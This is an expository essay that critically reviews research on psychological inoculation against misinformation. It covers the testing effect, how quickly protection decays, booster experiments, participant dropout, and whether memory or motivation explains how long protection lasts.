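Memory researchers have long known that people who have to recall or use what they have learned usually remember it better later than people who only review it. This is called the testing effect. People rely on it when they learn vocabulary by covering up one column of the list.

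In the *Bad News* experiments, researchers used players' ratings of posts as measurements, but rating the posts also gave players practice at applying what the game had taught. One post was the "HEARTBREAKING story" of a baby elephant that falls off a ledge while its mother cries for hours. To rate it, players had to recall the part of the game about exploiting emotions and decide whether the post did the same thing. They made 18 such judgements within minutes of finishing the game. In the first experiment, they had made 54 by the time they reached the final test.

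Subtracting the Tetris group's scores removes the effect of seeing the same posts repeatedly, because both groups rated them equally often. The Tetris group's ratings did drift down, from 3.47 to 3.20. But only the inoculated group had a lesson to rehearse, so any benefit from rehearsal stays in the difference between the groups and looks like durable protection.

If testing prolongs protection through rehearsal, a test before the game should do little, because players have nothing to rehearse yet. Consistent with this, two online studies of *Bad News* with 2,159 participants found that taking a pretest made no difference to the results.

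Testing does not always protect people from false information. The review *Retrieval practice enhances new learning* describes experiments in which people watched a video of an event, such as a terrorist attack, and later met an account of it with some details wrong. Those who had answered questions about the video before meeting the account could become more likely to accept the false details. Thomas, Gordon and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of testing can increase or decrease misinformation susceptibility*, found that whether testing raises or lowers susceptibility depends on the delay between the false account and the final test. The parallel with inoculation is loose, because these witnesses had learned facts about one event, not how to spot manipulation. Still, the findings suggest that recall alone may not be what helps, and that practice in applying the lesson matters.

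### Forty-eight hours with and without a test

Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, tested this directly by varying whether participants took an immediate post-test within a single experiment. In their first study, with 503 participants, some watched an inoculation video and rated social media posts straight afterwards, while others watched it and rated nothing until two days later. At two days, the researchers compared both groups with a control group on discernment, a measure that also avoids the earlier problem of general suspicion.

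| Group | Advantage over control after 48 hours (*d*) | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Video with an immediate post-test | 0.416 | .007 |
| Video without one | 0.010 | .854 |

The inoculation had a moderate effect when participants also spent a few minutes rating posts, but no detectable effect when they didn't. If this is right, much of the earlier evidence on durability comes from inoculation combined with a rating exercise, though the effect was attributed to inoculation alone.

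The estimate for the group without a post-test is imprecise. A *d* of 0.416 with a p-value of .007 implies a standard error of about 0.15. If the two groups were of similar size, the true effect without a post-test could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.3, so a small effect may well have survived the two days. Rehearsal clearly helped, but this result is too imprecise to support Capewell and colleagues' conclusion that lasting protection requires actively rehearsing and applying the lesson.

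Their second study, with 673 people and a game in place of the video, gave very similar results, so the pattern is unlikely to be a fluke of one sample or format. People who took the immediate post-test also remembered the game's lessons better. This better memory plausibly produced the protection, though that is an inference.

Capewell and colleagues also found no evidence that other material shown alongside the inoculation, such as unrelated videos, interfered with it. This matters because an inoculation video online usually appears among many others. But people who see one as an advertisement don't normally rate a set of posts afterwards, so the result without the post-test is the relevant one for an advertising campaign.

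### Putting the exercise into the game

If testing counts as practice, designers can use it deliberately. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (2024), Leder, Schellinger and colleagues had 191 people play *Bad News* and then rate 12 posts. After each post, half of them also learned whether it was fake or real, whether they had rated it correctly and which technique it used.

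Leder and colleagues had planned to count those immediate ratings as a result. After collecting the data, they decided that the rating task "should be seen as part of the training" and relied instead on ratings from a week later. They explained the change and published the original analysis in the supplement, which reduces the usual concern about changing an analysis after seeing the data.

A week later, players without feedback rated misinformation only 0.14 standard deviations lower than before the game, and their ratings of real news had not changed detectably. Feedback lowered ratings of misinformation by a further 0.56 standard deviations and raised ratings of real news by 1.03. So players who got feedback became better at telling the two apart, whereas the 2021 players had come to rate both lower.

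Some of that gain may be an artefact. Participants were praised only for ratings near the ends of the scale, which could have taught them to give extreme answers. Leder and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with more than 300 people, including a group that learned only whether each answer was right or wrong, and feedback again improved accuracy a week later. But everyone in both experiments played the game and rated posts immediately afterwards, so neither experiment tested what rating adds to the game or how much protection the game gives compared with no game.

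### When a test becomes a booster

Later summaries gradually changed how they described the tests in the first *Bad News* experiment. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation*, a 2021 paper, reports the result accurately: the benefits wore off after two months without further intervention and stayed intact for three months with repeated tests. It then reasonably treats boosters as an idea to test, calling for follow-up studies on the "intriguing suggestion" that brief booster episodes could extend the effect.

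By October 2025, the suggestion was being stated as a finding. In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) wrote that effects lasted three months or more when people received "brief reminders of the inoculation (so-called booster shots)". The three-month figure appears to come from the 2021 experiment, which two of the statement's authors helped run. But participants in that experiment were given posts to rate, with no reminders, no explanation and no repetition of the lesson.

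The looser wording is defensible. If the repeated ratings kept protection up, they worked as boosters, whatever the researchers intended. The advice that follows, that people need something more after the first lesson, is probably sound.

Even so, the summary doesn't describe the result fairly. A health department that reads "brief reminders" will probably send out a short message repeating the main points. The testing effect is a reason to expect this to work less well than making people practise, because being tested tends to help people remember more than going over the material again. The experiment didn't include such a message, so it doesn't show how long protection would last with one.

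The evidence that later tests prolong protection is also weaker than the evidence for the immediate test. Capewell and colleagues varied the immediate test within their experiments, but that test is part of the first dose. The claim that further tests over the following weeks maintained protection relies on comparing the first two *Bad News* experiments, which had different participants and different dropout. An accurate summary would be that protection lasted three months with regular practice, in one experiment that 118 people finished.

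### One test per person

If a test may change the person who takes it, a researcher measuring decay can test each person only once. Maertens's doctoral thesis, *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2022), treats repeated testing as one of the field's methodological problems.

The researcher randomly assigns each person to the inoculation or a control task, and to one post-test date, such as the same day, day 10 or day 30. Nobody rates any posts between the inoculation and that date. On each date, she compares the inoculated people with the control group. Because she tests different people on each date, those tested on day 30 have had no more practice than those tested on the first day.

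To measure how much testing itself contributes, a researcher can add a second inoculated group that is tested immediately as well as later, as Capewell and colleagues did. The difference between the two inoculated groups' later scores is the effect of the extra test.

Testing each person only once requires a much larger sample. With two groups, three test dates and 200 people per group at each date, repeated testing needs 400 participants, while one test per person needs 1,200. Dropout raises the number further and can distort the results if, for example, people who enjoyed the inoculation game are more likely to come back after a month than people who played Tetris. The design also can't show how any one person's resistance changes, only how the averages differ between groups.

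In *Reports on Task WP2.2 (inoculation and diffusion)*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2022) tested *Bad Vaxx*, a 15-minute game about four manipulation techniques such as fake expertise, for JITSUVAX, an EU-funded project on vaccine misinformation. They extended the design by recruiting 8,525 people and giving each a single post-test on a random day from 0 to 30, hoping to trace the whole curve of protection over those days. Most earlier studies had checked durability only at isolated moments, a weakness that Lu, Hu and colleagues (2023) noted in their review, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*.

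| Days after the game | Advantage over control in discernment (*d*) |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0.76 |
| 11 to 20 | 0.28 |
| 21 to 30 | 0.31 |

Only the first of these effects was statistically significant. The researchers read the pattern as fast early decay that then levels off, as they had predicted. They may be right, but the confidence interval for the first figure runs from 0.04 to 1.47, so the early drop could be large or absent. The sample was also split over 31 days, which left very few people on any one day. Of the people recruited, 3,805 passed the quality checks, but the degrees of freedom in the analysis of days 21 to 30 imply only about 125 people across all five groups.

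The version of *Bad Vaxx* in this study also ended with a feedback exercise like the one Leder and colleagues had tried, so all its players practised before they left, although each took only one post-test. Including the practice in the game is sensible because anyone who plays that version outside the laboratory will get it too, so the study measured the effect of the game as people use it. In five experiments published in 2025, Maertens and colleagues kept the single post-test but cut the number of test dates to three, so each estimate was based on far more people.

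## Five experiments in 2025 that followed protection for a month

In these experiments, Maertens and colleagues tested a text, a game and a short video on a similar schedule. They measured protection on the day of the inoculation and about 10 and 30 days later, and gave some participants a booster around day 10. All 11,759 people they analysed lived in the United States.

| Experiment | Inoculation | People analysed | Follow-up tests (days later) | Booster |
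|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text about the climate petition | 1,825 | 8 and 29 | The same text again |
| 2 | *Bad News* game | 674 | 9 and 29 | A five-minute version of the game |
| 3 | Video, long or short | 2,219 | 14 | None |
| 4 | Short video | 4,821 | 4, 10 and 30 | None |
| 5 | Short video | 2,220 | 29 | One of three videos |

The researchers recruited people for the first two experiments on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. For the other three they used a survey panel, with quotas to match the age and gender of the US population. They preregistered the experiments, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. In the first three experiments, each inoculated person took only one post-test. In the fifth, everyone took one straight after the first video and another a month later, which affects how to interpret its results.

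### The climate petition after a month

In the first experiment, the inoculation group read the 97 percent figure and the refutation of the petition on a single page, while the control group sorted words. Participants read the petition on the day of their test, just before they estimated how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change.

Among people tested on the first day, the petition lowered the control group's average estimate from 84.3 to 79.5 percent, while the inoculated group's estimate rose from 84.7 to 92.1 percent. The difference between the groups was *d* = 0.739 that day, 0.384 after 8 days and 0.281 after 29 days.

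The last figure was still statistically significant, although the researchers had predicted that the effect would last 10 days but not 30. They also calculated a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are if there is an effect than if there is none. At 29 days it was only about 2, which is very weak evidence, so they called the test of their prediction inconclusive.

These numbers measure the combined effect of the refutation and the 97 percent figure, because the control group saw neither. In the 2017 experiment, which separated them, the figure alone accounted for about 40 percent of the combined advantage over people who saw only the petition. The figure's effect also faded faster in the 2020 experiment, so some of the fall from 0.739 to 0.384 may come from people forgetting a number. Participants also have to give the same percentage in the post-test that they read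 in the text, so a reader who remembers "97" will do well even if she has forgotten everything about the petition.

### Working out the curve by hand

The half-life of an effect is the time it takes to shrink by half. If an effect loses the same share of its remaining strength every day, its half-life is constant and two measurements are enough to calculate it:

half-life = days between the tests × ln 2 ÷ ln(earlier *d* ÷ later *d*)

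Over the first 8 days, the half-life of protection was 8 × 0.693 ÷ ln(0.739 ÷ 0.384), or about 8.5 days. Over the next 21 days, it was 21 × 0.693 ÷ ln(0.384 ÷ 0.281), or about 47 days. If protection had kept halving every 8.5 days, the effect on day 29 would have been about 0.07, a quarter of the measured 0.281.

Maertens and colleagues describe the decay as comparable to an exponential forgetting curve, with most of the loss soon after the inoculation. A strictly exponential curve has a constant half-life, but these three estimates drop faster at first and more slowly later than such a curve would. Each estimate has a wide confidence interval, though, so curves of quite different shapes fit the data.

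| Day | Measured *d* (95% interval) | Half-life of 8.5 days | Half-life of 16 days | Quick fall to a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 (0.58 to 0.90) | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 0.38 (0.21 to 0.56) | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| 29 | 0.28 (0.09 to 0.47) | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 90 | not measured | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.28 |

The third of these columns starts slightly below the measured value and halves every 16 days. It stays inside all three intervals, so a constant half-life is still possible. The last column assumes that most of the protection has a half-life of under four days and that the remaining *d* of 0.28 never fades. It matches the three measured values almost exactly. Only a later test could distinguish the two, because after three months protection would be almost gone with the constant half-life but unchanged from one month under the last column's assumptions.

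Protection fell by 0.36 during the first 8 days, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.12 to 0.59, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Over the following three weeks, the estimated drop was 0.10, with an interval from about −0.15 to 0.36. Protection may have stopped falling on day 8, or it may have continued down to almost nothing. The half-life of 47 days is therefore little more than a guess, and the levelling off is plausible but unproven. *Bad Vaxx*, the vaccine game tested on random days over a month, produced a similar pattern with even less precise estimates.

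The researchers also argue that their results count against the old idea that protection takes a few days to develop. They suggest that the idea survived because earlier studies were too small to track how protection changes over time. However, McGuire predicted growth only against arguments that the inoculation text had not refuted, and this text refuted the same petition that people then read. The experiment also had no test between the first day and day 8, so it would have missed a brief rise on day 2 or 3. It does count against a peak at two weeks, since protection had roughly halved by day 8.

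### The game's effect at nine days

*Bad News* had the largest immediate effect of the three formats. On the first day, players rated misleading posts as less reliable than the control group did (*d* = 0.779). Nine days later, the difference had shrunk to *d* = 0.244 and was no longer statistically significant (p = .061). By day 29, ratings did not differ significantly among the control group, players who had received a booster and players who had not (p = .073).

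According to the paper's abstract, the game's effect appears to decay faster than those of the text and the video, which can last a month. The evidence for that difference is weak. The game had a *d* of 0.244 after nine days and the text had a *d* of 0.384 after eight, a gap well within what chance could produce. The game's result was less certain because its comparison included about 240 people, while the text's included more than 500. With 500 people, a *d* of 0.244 would have been significant.

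The interval around the nine-day estimate runs from −0.01 to 0.50, so anywhere from none to nearly two-thirds of the original effect could have remained. One of the journal's reviewers objected when an earlier draft described such results as "mixed" evidence or as bordering on significance. In their reply, published with the paper in the *Peer Review File*, the researchers agreed to write "no evidence" instead, or "inconclusive" where the Bayesian analysis only weakly favoured the absence of an effect, which is more careful wording than the abstract's.

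The control group in this experiment rated posts on all three dates, while each inoculated person took only one post-test. The researchers considered this harmless because repeated testing had little effect on control groups in earlier work. But a slight drift like that of the Tetris players in the first *Bad News* experiment would make the control group look slightly better protected by day 29, and the game's effect would then seem to have faded slightly more than it had.

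Even if the game's effect does fade faster than the text's, the format may not be the reason. The text covered a specific issue, and its readers then saw the same petition it had discussed, whereas the game taught techniques and its players rated unfamiliar posts. Maertens and colleagues think this explains the gap, because a specific lesson is easier to remember and its target is easier to recognise. They cite an earlier study in which the text and the game both taught techniques, and the text's effect faded faster. Neither comparison shows whether the effects of texts or games last longer in general.

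### Whether the video lasts two weeks or a month

The videos taught people to notice emotionally manipulative language, such as "horrific accident" in a headline instead of "serious accident". The long version lasted 108 seconds and the short version lasted 30. The third experiment showed that the short version could be as effective as the long one, so the researchers used only the short version afterwards.

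Viewers then rated how manipulative they found ten social media posts, each about a different news story. The researchers had written a manipulative and a neutral version of each post, and each viewer saw one of the two at random. Discernment was the difference between a viewer's ratings of the manipulative and the neutral posts. Because both versions reported the same news, viewers could not score well by knowing which topics tend to attract misinformation. A reviewer warned against treating this as a test of spotting false news, since a true story can also use manipulative language.

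In the fifth experiment, the video immediately improved discernment by a *d* of 0.295. Twenty-nine days later, the effect was still 0.230 among people who had received no booster, though the researchers had again predicted it would be gone. Chance could easily account for a decline this small. The abstract's statement that a video can remain effective for one month is based on this result.

According to the same paper's discussion section, however, the effects of the game and the video "lost significance within the first two weeks without a booster intervention". This is unlikely to be a last-minute mistake, because the researchers quoted nearly the same sentence to the reviewers in January 2024, more than a year before publication, and none questioned it.

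Both statements can be true, because they seem to rest on different experiments. In the third experiment, the people tested after two weeks had not rated any posts after watching the video, whereas everybody in the fifth had. The paper lists "quizzing participants in the form of posttesting" among the boosters that work, citing the contrast between these two experiments as evidence. By that reasoning, the fifth experiment's group without a booster had received one on the first day. Capewell and colleagues had already shown over two days that a video can work much better when people practise on some posts immediately afterwards. A more accurate abstract would have said that the effect of a 30-second video can last a month if viewers also complete a rating exercise.

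The fourth experiment, which used the same short video and also tested people after 30 days, makes this explanation less certain. Orosz, Faragó and colleagues (2024), in *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family*, reviewed an earlier version of the paper and counted only the text experiment and the fifth experiment as having significant effects after 29 days. This implies that the fourth found no significant effect. Yet a note on the fourth experiment's statistics mentions an immediate post-test. If the people who returned after 30 days had taken that test, practice was not enough to preserve a detectable effect for them.

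Chance may explain part of the disagreement. When the true effect is around 0.2, one experiment can easily detect it and another miss it. Answering the question directly would require repeating Capewell and colleagues' comparison with a final test after a month instead of 48 hours.

Orosz and colleagues also included practice in a programme in Hungary that had a lasting effect. Students read about six strategies for spotting misinformation, then wrote a letter explaining them in their own words to an older relative. Four weeks later, without a booster, the students could tell real from fake political news better than a control group (*d* = 0.21), though the researchers had not preregistered this analysis. The programme also appealed to the students' wish to protect their families, so its effect can't be credited to the writing alone.

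### What the boosters added

The text booster repeated the original page exactly. On day 29, people who had read the page twice scored well above the control group (*d* = 0.475). Those who had read it only once still scored above the control group (*d* = 0.281), so the booster added only 0.194, or about 3.7 percentage points in the estimate of scientific agreement.

That gain was not statistically significant (p = .085) after a correction for comparing three groups. Researchers make this correction because multiple comparisons make chance findings more likely. Without it, the p-value would have been about .03. The researchers hadn't preregistered this comparison, and its Bayes factor of 0.66 is slight evidence for no difference. A second reading probably helped a little, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

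A booster also makes the lesson more recent. People who read the text twice had last seen it about 21 days before the final test, compared with 29 days for those who read it once. At the slower of the two decay rates above, a single reading would leave a *d* of about 0.32 after 21 days. The boosted group's 0.475 is higher, which suggests that two readings are better than one recent reading, but the difference is again within the margin of error. To test this, the researchers would have needed a group that first read the text on day 8.

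In the booster for *Bad News*, players chose three techniques they wanted to revise and used them in a new five-minute chapter. A comparison of all three groups on day 29 found no significant difference, so there is no clear evidence that the booster protected anyone. With roughly 110 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a useful effect. The discussion nevertheless lists this kind of booster among those "shown to be effective". The booster did improve a separate outcome, how well people remembered the original lesson.

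In the fifth experiment, everyone watched a second video about nine days after the first. Some saw the inoculation video again. Others saw a "threat" video, which used emotional music to warn about manipulative content but didn't explain how it works. A third group saw a "memory" video, which repeated the explanation without the music or the warnings. The rest saw an unrelated video. The researchers compared each group with people who saw unrelated videos both times.

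| Second video | *d* on day 29 (95% interval) | Share of the initial 0.295 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.230 (0.09 to 0.37) | 78% |
| Threat | 0.258 (0.12 to 0.40) | 87% |
| Inoculation again | 0.250 (0.12 to 0.38) | 85% |
| Memory | 0.440 (0.30 to 0.58) | 149% |

The paper gives the memory group's retention as 100 percent, not 149. It does not explain why, but the researchers appear to have capped retention at 100 percent. They call these percentages descriptive, meaning they did not test them statistically. That caution is sensible, because for people without a booster, the day 29 interval alone is consistent with retention anywhere from about 30 to 125 percent.

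The memory-video group's advantage over the control group was larger after a month than on the first day, so "100 percent retention" is also misleading because it suggests that the video only prevented decay. The memory video may have worked partly as further instruction, by teaching people something new or helping them understand the first video better.

The table compares each inoculated group with people who were never inoculated. For discernment, the article doesn't report a test of any booster against the first dose alone, but the published figures allow a rough one. The memory group's discernment score was 0.30 points higher than the no-booster group's, with a standard error of about 0.10. A difference of three standard errors is unlikely to be due to chance, even after correcting for the ten possible pairs among five groups. The gain from the memory video is equivalent to a *d* of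 about 0.2. Repeating the original video added 0.02 points and the threat video added 0.04, so neither made a noticeable difference.

The memory video did much better than a repetition, which is odd because both explained the same technique. People may pay less attention to a video they have already seen, or the music and warnings may distract from the explanation. The statistical evidence for this difference is also weaker than for the difference between the memory video and no booster, so another experiment might not find it. It is less surprising that the threat video failed. John Banas, one of the two researchers behind the 2010 meta-analysis, reviewed the paper and doubted that this booster "was ever going to work", because it gave viewers nothing to think through. He still called the paper perhaps the best inoculation study he had ever read.

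The University of Oxford's public summary of the findings, *New research reveals psychological ‘booster shots’ can strengthen resistance to misinformation* (2025), describes the boosters as improving both memory and resistance over time. The memory video did improve resistance, and the repeated text may have, but the other three boosters had no clear benefit for resistance.

### Whether a month is long-term

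An anonymous reviewer thought the phrase "long-term resistance" in the title was unfair, arguing that nobody would call a medical vaccine effective in the long run because it worked for 30 days. The reviewer also wanted the researchers to drop the word "inoculation", partly because it might lead the public to think that real vaccines wear off as quickly.

The researchers kept both terms. They replied that the comparison with vaccines concerns the procedure and does not imply the same outcome. On the title, they pointed out that memory research classes anything that lasts longer than a few seconds as long-term. That is correct technical usage, but most readers of a headline about misinformation won't understand the term that way. The researchers did add a passage to the paper that acknowledges that psychological inoculation generally protects less than a vaccine and wears off sooner.

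In the same reply, the researchers said protection would "very likely" last for many months if people had more than five boosters, as some have had against COVID-19. Memory research gives this some support, since repeated learning tends to slow forgetting. But the prediction is untested, because nobody in these five experiments received more than one planned booster or took a test more than about a month later.

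### The people who did not come back

The day-30 results include only the people who were still taking part. In the first experiment, 48 percent of those due for the last test had dropped out, and in the second, 47 percent had. The fourth experiment lost 28 percent by day 30, and the fifth lost 60 percent. Pay was modest, with participants in the text experiment receiving 50 pence for the first session and 85 pence for the last.

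The most obvious problem is lower precision, because the groups were smaller than planned. The text experiment ended up with about 260 people per group instead of 328, and the game experiment with 135 instead of 220. The researchers acknowledge that the game's smaller groups may partly explain why some of its effects were not significant.

Dropout can also change the makeup of the sample. The video experiments recruited from the same panel with the same kind of quotas. Participants in the third and fourth averaged about 46 years old, while those who completed all three parts of the fifth averaged 53, so younger people probably dropped out more often. People who stay in long studies also tend to be more conscientious or more interested. If they remember a lesson better, the results overstate how well protection lasts in the general population.

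Losing half the participants biases the comparison between inoculated and control groups only if different kinds of people leave each group. Maertens and colleagues found that dropout rates differed between groups by less than 10 percentage points in the first, second and fifth experiments, and by less than 5 in the other two. A gap of nearly 10 points could still distort the results. For example, 52 of every 100 control participants might return, but only 43 of every 100 inoculated ones. If the nine extra people who left would have scored one standard deviation below the inoculated people who stayed, their absence would add about 0.17 to *d*, compared with a total effect of 0.281 for the text on day 29.

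That example is deliberately pessimistic, and uneven dropout could just as easily make protection look weaker as stronger. In the text experiment, the researchers also adjusted for the estimate each person gave before the inoculation, which removes some of the possible bias, but not bias from differences that only appear later.

Dropout also affects the decay estimates because the first-day results include people who would not have returned for a later session. In the fifth experiment, the initial *d* of 0.295 comes from 5,703 people, and the later effects come from the 2,220 who stayed. If the video initially worked better on those 2,220, comparing the two groups would understate their decay. The researchers could check this by recalculating the initial effect for the same 2,220 people, who all rated posts on the first day. This check isn't possible in the text experiment, because each person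 took only one post-test.

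## Does memory for the message explain how long protection lasts?

The most successful booster in the 2025 experiments repeated the explanation of the manipulation technique but left out the warnings. Maertens and colleagues take this as evidence that protection fades mainly because people forget the lesson. If they are right, designers of inoculations should shift effort from alarming people to helping them remember.

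### Motivation, memory or both

Suppose a woman read about the petition's fake signatures three weeks ago, and a friend now shares the petition. According to the motivation account, which follows from McGuire's work, she resists it if she still feels her belief is under threat and wants to defend it. Her protection fades as that motivation fades. According to the memory account, she resists if she can recall what was wrong with the petition, and her protection fades as she forgets. The right booster would therefore be a fresh warning if protection depends on motivation, or a repeated explanation if it depends on memory.

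Maertens combined motivation and memory in one model in his doctoral thesis, *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation*. In this model, a sense of threat motivates people to learn the refutation, so they remember it better, and how long they stay protected depends mostly on what they remember. A reminder of the content should therefore prolong protection even in people who feel no more threatened than before, while a warning without the content should do little.

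McGuire also held that people need both a motive to defend their beliefs and material to defend them with. The newer model differs from his mainly in treating memory as the chief reason protection lasts.

### Remembering the message, or one's own thoughts about it

In a wartime study by the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues, American soldiers watched a film about the Battle of Britain. Over the following weeks they forgot its facts, but their opinions moved further in the film's direction. This fits poorly with a common assumption among early persuasion researchers that people have to remember a message for its effect on their opinions to last.

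In 1964 Watts and McGuire studied which parts of a message people need to remember. Foster (1968) describes their experiment in *The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength*. Participants received four persuasive messages, and the researchers measured their opinions and recall over the next six weeks. People who remembered which side a message had taken, and who recognised its arguments, kept more of the change in opinion, which supports the memory account.

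After one week, people who remembered what a message was about were more influenced by it than people who had forgotten, but after six weeks they were less influenced. By then, some of the people who had forgotten the topic may have absorbed the opinion without remembering where it came from.

Recall dropped quickly and then levelled off, as forgetting usually does, while the change in opinion faded more steadily. If the opinion change had depended on recall alone, it should have faded just as quickly in the first days. Foster concludes that lasting opinion change may depend only partly on memory for the message.

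Another explanation, which Anthony Greenwald offered in 1968, is that people are persuaded by their own thoughts in response to a message, so those thoughts are what they need to remember. Someone who reads about the petition and thinks "my uncle would sign anything" may remember that objection long after she has forgotten the percentages. On a test of the text's contents, she would appear to have forgotten the lesson. Wood (1982), in *The retrieval of attitude relevant information from memory*, applied similar reasoning to resistance. People whose attitudes rest on their own beliefs and experiences have plenty of material for answering an opposing message, wherever that material came from.

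Both views can be right, depending on how much people think about the message. Mackie and Asuncion (1990) varied this in two experiments in *On-Line and Memory-Based Modification of Attitudes*. People's attitudes matched their recall of the message's content more closely when they thought little about it, and followed their own thoughts about it when they thought more. Memory for content may therefore matter more after a 30-second video than after a game that keeps players thinking for 15 minutes.

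How long attitude change lasts also depends on a person's purpose in reading. *Discovery of Reliable Attitude Change Persistence Resulting from a Transmitter Tuning Set* reports four studies with 508 people, some of whom expected to pass a message on to others. Among those who did, attitude change persisted better than among other readers two to five months later, with no booster. This may partly explain the lasting effect of the Hungarian programme, in which students wrote to a relative about what they had learned.

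These studies all concern lasting persuasion, and resistance to persuasion may depend more on memory. A person can keep an opinion after forgetting the reasons for it, but to spot a manipulative technique in a post she has never seen, she has to apply something she learned.

In *Attitude accessibility as an alternative explanation for how inoculation confers resistance*, Pfau, Roskos-Ewoldsen and colleagues followed 333 people over 36 days and found that inoculation works partly by making a person's own attitude easier to bring to mind. In 2005 Pfau's group extended the idea to associative networks, in which each idea is a node linked to others. For a reader of the climate text, "scientists agree" might gain links to "fake petition" and "Spice Girls", so that seeing the petition brings the rest to mind. Among 298 participants, inoculation added both nodes and links, and these changes contributed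 to resistance.

Threat and counterarguing also contributed, as John Banas pointed out in his review of the 2025 paper. He wrote in the *Peer Review File* that Pfau had not considered memory and threat to be competing explanations. Maertens and colleagues accepted the point but maintained that memory matters more for how long protection lasts.

### What the memory test could pick up

Maertens and colleagues measured memory with their 12-question test and motivation with three statements, then compared the two. Eight of the test questions were yes-or-no and four were multiple choice. The sample multiple-choice question in the text experiment had five options, so someone guessing at random would get nearly 5 out of 12. The average score was 7.5.

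The memory test's questions were not very consistent with one another. Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1, is high when people who do well on one question also tend to do well on the others. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. Alpha for the memory test was 0.57 in the text experiment, 0.66 in the game experiment and 0.57 in the last video experiment, compared with 0.90, 0.81 and 0.81 for the motivation scale.

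A noisy test makes a real correlation look weaker than it is. With a reliability of 0.57, a true correlation of 0.40 between memory and protection would appear as about 0.30, because the true correlation is multiplied by the square root of the reliability. Yet memory still predicted protection better than motivation did, which counts in favour of the memory account.

The motivation scale was more consistent, but it's less clear what it measured. One of its three statements, "I feel ready to argue against manipulative headlines", is closer to confidence than to motivation. The statement that asks about motivation most directly says that thinking about misinformation "motivates me to resist", and the researchers reported in their reply to Banas that the scale would become more consistent without it.

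Neither scale measured people's own thoughts, so the main analysis could not test Greenwald's explanation. In the video experiments, participants did list as many concepts related to the video's theme as they could, about two on average, but the researchers treated this measure as exploratory.

### What the mediation models found

Maertens and colleagues then used mediation models, which split an inoculation's effect into the part that appears to work through memory or motivation and the part left over. Suppose watching a video raises memory by 2 points and, among people who watched the same video, each extra point of memory goes with 0.1 points more discernment. The effect attributed to memory is then 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 points of discernment. If the whole effect is 0.34 points, the remaining 0.14 has some other explanation.

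In the text experiment, the inoculation appeared to work through both memory and motivation. In the game experiment, only memory predicted how people rated misleading posts, while motivation predicted memory, a pattern that matches the combined model. In the last video experiment, memory and motivation together accounted for the effect, which the researchers called full mediation. When they ranked the predictors by importance, memory ranked first across the formats. Banas noted that motivation came second in several experiments.

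The calculation has two steps, from video to memory and from memory to resistance, and random assignment supports only the first. Because chance decided who saw the video, the researchers can be confident that it raised memory scores. That result is expected, since the control group was asked about a lesson it had never seen. But people were not randomly assigned to remember well or badly. A viewer who concentrates will probably both remember the video better and read the test posts more carefully, and her good ratings will be counted as an effect of memory. Resistance may also improve memory, since someone who has used the lesson in daily life may remember it better as a result.

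In the text experiment, memory and protection are also linked partly because anyone who remembers the 97 percent figure knows the best answer to the question that measures protection.

Even if the mediation result for day 29 were sound, it would explain why some protection remains on that day, not why the rest was lost. To show that forgetting causes the decline, researchers would have to find that people who forgot more also lost more protection. The text and game experiments could not test this because they tested each participant only once after the intervention, and in the last video experiment the first test may itself have helped people remember.

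On day 29 of the text experiment, average motivation did not differ detectably between people who had read the inoculation twice, once or not at all (p = .731). The game experiment gave the same result. Motivation could therefore explain little of the difference between the groups by then, whatever it contributed on the first day.

### More memory without more protection

Boosters allow a stronger test because the researchers assigned them at random and meant them to change memory. The table compares each boosted group on day 29 with people who had only the first dose. All figures are differences in *d*, and those for protection in the video experiment are approximate.

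| Booster | Memory | Motivation | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text repeated | +0.74 | No clear change | +0.19 |
| Five-minute game | +0.54 | No clear change | No clear gain |
| Video repeated | +0.33 | +0.06 | +0.02 |
| Memory video | +0.27 | +0.12 | +0.21 |
| Threat video | +0.10 | +0.02 | +0.03 |

The boosters that repeated or practised the lesson all improved memory, and no booster clearly raised motivation, which fits the memory account. However, protection did not rise in proportion to memory, as it should have if memory were all that mattered. The repeated text improved memory far more than the memory video did, but added about the same amount of protection. This comparison is loose because the two boosters come from experiments that used different tests.

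The results for the two videos are harder to dismiss because they come from one experiment with one memory test. Watching the original video again raised memory scores by 0.66 points out of 12, and the memory video raised them by 0.54, a difference that chance could easily produce. Yet discernment rose by 0.02 points with the repeated video and by 0.30 with the memory video. Each extra point of memory therefore came with 0.03 points of discernment in the repeated-video group and 0.56 in the memory-video group. In a simple mediation model, this rate is the same for everyone, so the model can't fit both results unless one of them is due to chance.

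The test may have measured the wrong kind of memory. One question asked which example the video had used to show emotional language in headlines. Rewatching the video is ideal preparation for that question, but it may help viewers less in judging a headline about a different subject. The memory video may have given viewers a clearer idea of the general rule. A better test of the memory account would ask people to explain the rule or apply it to new examples.

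The failure of the threat video leaves the motivation account largely untested, though Maertens and colleagues also count it as evidence for the dominant role of memory. The video was meant to increase motivation but raised it by only 0.03 points on a seven-point scale, so the experiment can't show what a larger increase would do. The result is still a good reason not to use that video.

### Thinking of the lesson at the right moment

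People can remember a lesson and still not think of it when they need it. Hovland's group came across this problem while studying the sleeper effect, in which people at first reject a message because they distrust its source but are more persuaded by it weeks later. According to Kumkale and Albarracín, in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, the researchers first assumed that people had forgotten the source, but memory tests showed that people could still name it. Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed in 1951 that the link between the source and the message had weakened, so people no longer thought of the source when they considered the topic.

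Someone could likewise score 12 out of 12 on the video test and still read about a "horrific accident" without noticing the adjective. The experiments probably understate this problem, because asking people to rate a post reminds them to look for such wording.

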